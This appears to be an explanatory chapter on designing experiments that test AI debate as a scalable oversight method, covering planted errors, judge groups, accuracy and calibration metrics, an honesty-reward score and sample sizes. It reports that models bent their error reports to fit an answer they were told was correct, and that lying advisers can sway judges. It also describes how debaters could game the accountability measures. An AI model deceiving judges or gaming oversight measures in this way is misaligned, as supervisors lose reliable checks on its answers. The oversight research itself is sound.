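The experimenters start with questions whose answers they know but most judges couldn't work out alone, such as hard physics problems. They have to check the answer key before using it, because an error could cause a judge's correct answer to be marked wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for testing AI models, and found that 16 of the official answers were wrong or made no physical sense.

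For each question, the experimenters prepare two step-by-step solutions, one correct and one with a single false step that leads to a wrong answer. In the bridge case, the false step might be the claim that the heaviest vehicle on the road weighs 20 tonnes.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, similarly planted errors, using wrong calculations and false premises, and checked by hand that each altered solution contained exactly one. Participants had to find the error and choose its type from a list that included types the researchers had not planted. This helped to distinguish people who had understood the error from people who were merely suspicious.

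Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own, so Yeadon's team used natural mistakes. Experts then had to locate each one. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the step where it first went wrong. Planted errors are therefore better for the main test, because their location is certain. Repeating the test on a smaller set of natural errors would show whether the results carry over.

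The experiment should also include some solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 of these among 237 solutions by leading models. The truth measures won't detect the faulty reasoning, but someone who checks it should.

### Four groups of judges

The experimenters randomly assign each judge one of four groups and either the correct or the wrong answer to one question. The judge states the probability that the answer is correct, receives whatever help their group gets, then gives a new probability and a verdict.

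| Group | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | The question and the proposed answer |
| Consultancy | The full solution, and an adviser who defends it and takes questions |
| One independent critique | The full solution, and one assessment by a critic who may agree or disagree with it |
| Full debate | The full solution, a critique, the proposer's rebuttal and further exchanges |

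The last three groups use the same solution word for word, so any difference between them comes from the argument about it. Word limits should be the same too, since Kenton's team found that judges tended to believe whoever wrote more. The critic doesn't know whether a solution contains a planted error. If the experimenters told it, they would learn only how well it can explain an error, not whether it can find one.

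The experimenters then give the material to checkers, people or models that took no part in judging. Each checker has ten minutes to decide whether the solution contains an error and to mark the first false step. Other checkers get only the solution. Without that comparison, nobody could tell whether a debate helped the checkers or they would have found the error anyway.

The checkers mustn't know the judge's verdict, because it could sway whether they report errors. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven AI models the same solutions and changed only the answer they described as correct. When the models were told that a flawed solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of flawed solutions in which they reported errors was 66 percentage points lower than when they were told the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were told no answer. When they were told that a wrong answer contradicting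 a sound solution was correct, the share of sound solutions in which they reported errors rose by 58 points. In 83% of these new false alarms, the models blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, so they appeared to have found a real flaw.

A judge's verdict carries less authority than an answer described as certainly correct, so it would probably influence checkers less. But a checker who knows the verdict might still look for reasons to agree with it. The experimenters should record the judge's written reasons, as Liu and colleagues recommend, and withhold those from the checkers too.

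### Measuring the truth effect

Each verdict adds to one of four counts: correct answers that judges accept (*a*), wrong answers they accept (*b*), correct answers they reject (*c*) and wrong answers they reject (*d*).

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | (*a* + *d*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) |
| Accuracy gain | Accuracy after debate minus accuracy in a baseline group |
| False acceptance rate | *b* ÷ (*b* + *d*) |
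| Matthews correlation | (*ad* − *bc*) ÷ √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)] |
| Calibration, by the Brier score | The average of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the judge's probability that the answer is correct, and *x* is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't |
| Net corrections | The share of judges who changed from wrong to right, minus the share who changed from right to wrong |

The experimenters should report the accuracy gain over each baseline separately. They should also split the results into correct and wrong answers, so that readers can calculate the accuracy for an adviser who is wrong less than half the time.

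False acceptance is especially harmful when the verdicts train a model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. In the three pairings where debate helped, it cut the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. But a judge can reduce this rate to zero by rejecting every answer, so the rate is useful only alongside the other measures.

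The Matthews correlation is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Kenton and colleagues used it because it depends on all four counts, so it can reveal a judge who has become too easy or too hard to convince. If a judge accepts everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which researchers usually treat as 0.

Calibration measures whether judges are as reliable as they think they are. A perfect Brier score is 0, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so consultancy left them worse calibrated than if they had answered 50% every time. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right only 75% of the time. Both teams asked for confidence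 on a scale from 0 to 100, which people can misunderstand. Someone who picks one of two answers and reports a confidence of 30 can't mean that the answer has a 30% chance of being right, or they would have picked the other one. Asking for the probability that a particular answer is correct avoids this problem.

Within each group, the change in accuracy equals the share of judges corrected minus the share misled, but the two shares are worth reporting separately. Suppose ten judges in 100 are corrected and none misled under one protocol, while 30 are corrected and 20 misled under another. Both protocols raise accuracy by ten points, but a dishonest debater talks far more judges out of the right answer under the second. Rahman and colleagues found that among judges who started out right but unsure, 12% switched to the wrong answer after a debate and 41% after a consultancy.

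### Whether honesty pays

A judge's accuracy depends partly on how honest the advisers are. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate this with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When they tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct answer over 90% of the time, so a judge who checked nothing would have matched that accuracy. But a model that lied would have persuaded this judge just as often as one that told the truth.

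Their agent score difference measures how much better a model does by arguing for the true answer than for a false one. The researchers run the protocol twice on each question. In one run, the model argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability of *p*(true). In the other, the model argues for the false answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability of *p*(false). The agent score difference is log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

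If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 using natural logarithms. A positive difference means that honesty is rewarded more than lying, and a negative one means the reverse. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is 0.

The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations, and a persuasive adviser might convince the judge of either answer. In a debate where identical debaters speak at the same time, the judge would see the same transcript in both runs, so the two probabilities would add up to 1. The agent score difference is then just another way of expressing how accurate the judge's beliefs are.

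Logarithms become infinite if the judge gives an answer zero probability, so the researchers used a version based on the Brier score in their experiment. This version equals twice the difference between the two probabilities, so it ranges from −2 to 2. They tested it on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, in four formats | 1.37 to 1.42 |
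| The judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer, with no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, in four formats | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Consultancy did much worse than a single one-sided argument, which suggests that this judge was easier to manipulate when it talked to the adviser. Debate's advantage over the judge alone was small, and the researchers describe the experiment as a demonstration. The method also relies on models lying competently when told to, and a model that had learned to deceive might lie better.

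The four-group experiment uses the correct and flawed solutions to each question for the two runs. The experimenters compare the probability that judges give the correct answer with the probability that they give the wrong one. They should look at the worst questions as well as the average, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend, because a protocol that usually rewards honesty may still reward lying on the few questions where a mistake would be disastrous.

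### Measuring the accountability effect

The accountability effect has four parts, and each needs its own measure. To measure whether reasons are explicit, the experiment counts only decisive claims, those that would undermine the conclusion if they were false. For the bridge, these include claims about the weight of the heaviest lorry but not the colour of the steel.

| Part of the effect | Measure | How someone could game it | How to make that harder |
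|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons are explicit | Share of decisive claims with support that a reader can look up or recalculate | Cite a 300-page report without a page number, or leave the weakest claim unstated | List the decisive claims beforehand, count any missing ones as unsupported, and open the sources |
| Reasons are open to challenge | Share of challenges that receive an answer | Write a long reply that avoids the point, or have the opponent ask easy questions | Write the challenges beforehand, and count only a relevant answer, a concession or a withdrawal |
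| Others can check the reasons | Share of planted errors that fresh checkers locate | Object to every step, so that some objection is bound to be right | Count false alarms on sound solutions |
| Errors are costly | Share of false claims that a debater repeats after a penalty | Reword the claim or merely hint at it | Match claims by their meaning, and count new false claims too |

To make the groups comparable, the experimenters would write perhaps three challenges to each solution in advance, keep them from the debaters, and check every transcript for answers. If they counted only the challenges people raised, a consultancy in which one easy question was asked and answered would score 100%. Since nobody replies to the critic in the single-critique group, using fixed challenges would also help show what later readers lose without a rebuttal, even if judges do equally well without one.

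False alarms matter because a checker who objects to everything will find every planted error. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without, and examined the pairs in which the models judged both notes wrong. On one set of notes, the models pointed to the faulty sentence in an average of 70% of these pairs, and in 38% they also pointed to the matching sentence in the correct note. Locating an error therefore shows little unless the checker would have passed the correct version. The experimenters should give the two versions to different checkers, because anyone who saw both could compare them.

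Testing whether a penalty works requires two debates. After the first, experts confirm which of a debater's claims were false, and the experimenters tell the debater and deduct points for a random half of those claims. The debater then argues about another question where the same claims would be useful. If it repeats fewer of the penalised claims than of the others, the penalty reduced repetition. Without the unpenalised claims for comparison, a fall in repetition might show only that the debater had learned the claims were false. A model that doesn't remember earlier debates would need the corrections and penalties in its instructions, or training that included them in its reward.

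Readers' opinions about which transcripts are clearest could be misleading, though they would be simpler to collect. The 50 participants in Lim and colleagues' study preferred solutions that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The formats they preferred also led to more false alarms.

The experimenters shouldn't average the four measures into one score, because a debater could then make up for claims that nobody can check by answering many minor challenges.

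### Two invented protocols

Suppose the experimenters test two protocols, each on 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 85 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 25 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Errors that fresh checkers locate | 30% | 70% |
| Wrong answers expected to remain after an audit | 17.5 | 9 |

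Protocol A is better on every measure of truth. Its accuracy is (85 + 75) ÷ 200, or 80%. Its Matthews correlation is (85 × 75 − 25 × 15) ÷ √(110 × 90 × 100 × 100), which is 6,000 ÷ 9,950, or about 0.60.

Fresh checkers then audit all the accepted answers, and the developer withdraws any answer in which they locate an error. Each protocol has accepted 110 answers, so the audits take the same amount of work. Under Protocol A, the checkers miss 70% of the 25 wrong answers, which leaves 17.5 on average. Under Protocol B, they miss 30% of 30, which leaves 9. Protocol B is less accurate, but it leaves about half as many wrong answers in use. Protocol A would match it only if its checkers located 64% of errors, since 36% of 25 is also 9.

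One of the two assumptions behind this result is that checkers find errors in the answers judges accepted as reliably as in flawed answers generally. They may well do worse, because an error that fooled a judge is probably harder to see. If Protocol B's checkers located only 40% of the errors in accepted answers, 18 would remain, slightly more than under Protocol A with its original rate. The experimenters should therefore measure separately how often checkers find the errors in accepted answers.

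The other assumption is that checkers raise no false alarms. Under that assumption, Protocol A ends with 32.5 mistakes (17.5 wrong answers in use and 15 correct ones rejected), and Protocol B ends with 29 (9 and 20). Protocol B would make more mistakes overall if its checkers also threw out more than about 4% of the 80 correct answers it had accepted, while Protocol A's checkers threw out none.

The better choice also depends on how common wrong answers are. If only 50 answers in 1,000 are wrong, Protocol B leaves about four fewer wrong answers in use than Protocol A, but rejects about 48 more correct ones. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for bridge designs, but probably not for film recommendations. If there is no audit, or it comes after people have acted on the answers, Protocol A protects them better because it is more accurate.

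### How many judgments it takes

Suppose accuracy is 60% in one group and 70% in another. A common standard is to design a test with an 80% chance of detecting a difference like this (its power), while accepting a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no real difference. The number of judgments needed in each group is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)²

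The figure 0.65 is the average of the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% level in a two-sided test, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The result is (1.322 + 0.564)² ÷ 0.01, or about 356 judgments per group and 1,424 for all four. If the experimenters compare debate with each of the other three groups and tighten the 5% level to allow for three tests, they need about 475 per group.

Smaller differences take many more judgments to detect, about 1,470 per group for a rise from 60% to 65%. In the invented example, reliably detecting the difference between 80% and 75% accuracy would take about 1,094 judgments per protocol, so the 200 answers tested under each are far too few. But 24 flawed transcripts per protocol would be enough to detect the difference between locating 30% and 70% of errors. A modest experiment could therefore detect a large accountability effect but miss a small truth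 effect, and researchers might wrongly conclude that debate had no effect on accuracy.

These figures assume that the judgments are independent. Rahman and colleagues analysed 448 debate sessions but recruited only 68 judges, and those who took part in debates judged nearly nine each. One person's verdicts tend to resemble each other, because some people are more careful or know more about the subject. If the correlation between one judge's verdicts were 0.1, 448 sessions at nine per judge would give about as much information as 249 independent ones. The same problem arises when many judges answer the same few questions, since the result may depend on which questions the experimenters chose.

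Carro and colleagues showed each person only one debate, so no one judged twice. They calculated beforehand that they needed at least 200 people to detect a medium-sized effect, and they recruited 507, or about 100 for each of their five conditions. A comparison between two groups of that size would have roughly a one in three chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy. Their main test instead compared people's answers before and after a debate, which usually takes fewer participants. It shows whether people improved, but not whether they would have improved as much with a different kind of help.

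AI judges make large samples easier to collect, because the same model can judge every question under every protocol. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used this matched design on up to 976 programming tasks. In the two pairings where debate appeared to make no difference, the experiment could reliably detect only gains of about 3 to 5 points or more, so debate may still have had a smaller benefit.

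A thousand verdicts from one model are mostly evidence about that model. When the researchers replaced one judge with a larger model, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge needed less help. An experiment needs many different judge models to support conclusions about AI judges in general.

### When there is no answer key

Scalable oversight is most useful for questions that nobody can yet answer. On those questions, experimenters can't calculate accuracy, false acceptance, the Matthews correlation or the Brier score. They can't calculate the agent score difference either, because they don't know which side is honest. They can still count how often judges change their minds, but they can't tell how often the change is an improvement.

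Most of the accountability measures still work when nobody can prove which answer is correct. In a debate about tax policy, for example, the experimenters can plant a false statistic in an argument and see whether checkers find it. They can also check whether debaters answer challenges and give support that can be verified. They can penalise repeated falsehoods, but only for claims that somebody can verify separately.

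Planted errors can also test the judges, to a limited extent. If judges are just as likely to accept an argument after experimenters replace a decisive fact with a false one, that fact probably had little influence on their verdict. If they are less likely to accept it, they noticed something, but their original verdict could still have been wrong.

Experts could supply provisional answers, but these can be uncertain even in physics. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, human annotators and an independent debate between two AI models agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both named a step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time. Even when checkers agree, they may share a mistake.

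The best available way to test whether debate leads judges to the truth is probably to use questions that experts can answer but judges can't, or forecasts that can be checked later. Neither fully represents the questions that matter most. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive arguments may be much harder to distinguish from sound ones when a question has no objective answer. A protocol that makes judges more accurate on mathematics might therefore make them more confident on policy without making them more accurate.

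### Results that would count against each view

The experimenters should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and which comparisons they will rely on. With many protocols and measures, some result is likely to favour debate by chance.

If judges in a large enough experiment did no better after a debate than when they answered alone, that would cast serious doubt on the claim that debate leads judges to the truth. A gain over consultancy would not support the claim if the gain disappeared once the results were reweighted for an adviser who is usually right. If one critique helped judges as much as a full debate, the benefit would come from the critique rather than from the exchange that followed it.

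In a small experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, more persuasive debaters had a larger agent score difference, meaning that honesty gave them a greater advantage over deception. If this trend reversed with stronger models, debate would become less reliable as supervisors came to need it more.

The accountability view fails its most direct test if new checkers find no more errors with a debate transcript than with the solution alone, or if they find more only because they object to everything. In either case, a high share of answered challenges would show only that the debaters had learned to sound responsive. If debaters repeated penalised claims as often as unpenalised ones, the penalty would not have discouraged falsehoods.

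The experiment could also show that the two effects are hard to separate in practice. If the protocols that produced the most accurate verdicts always produced the transcripts that were easiest to check, supervisors could choose a protocol on either measure, and could use the accountability measures as a rough guide to accuracy on questions without an answer key. If protocols often ranked differently on the two measures, as Protocols A and B do, good reasons in a transcript would be poor evidence that the judge had reached the right answer.
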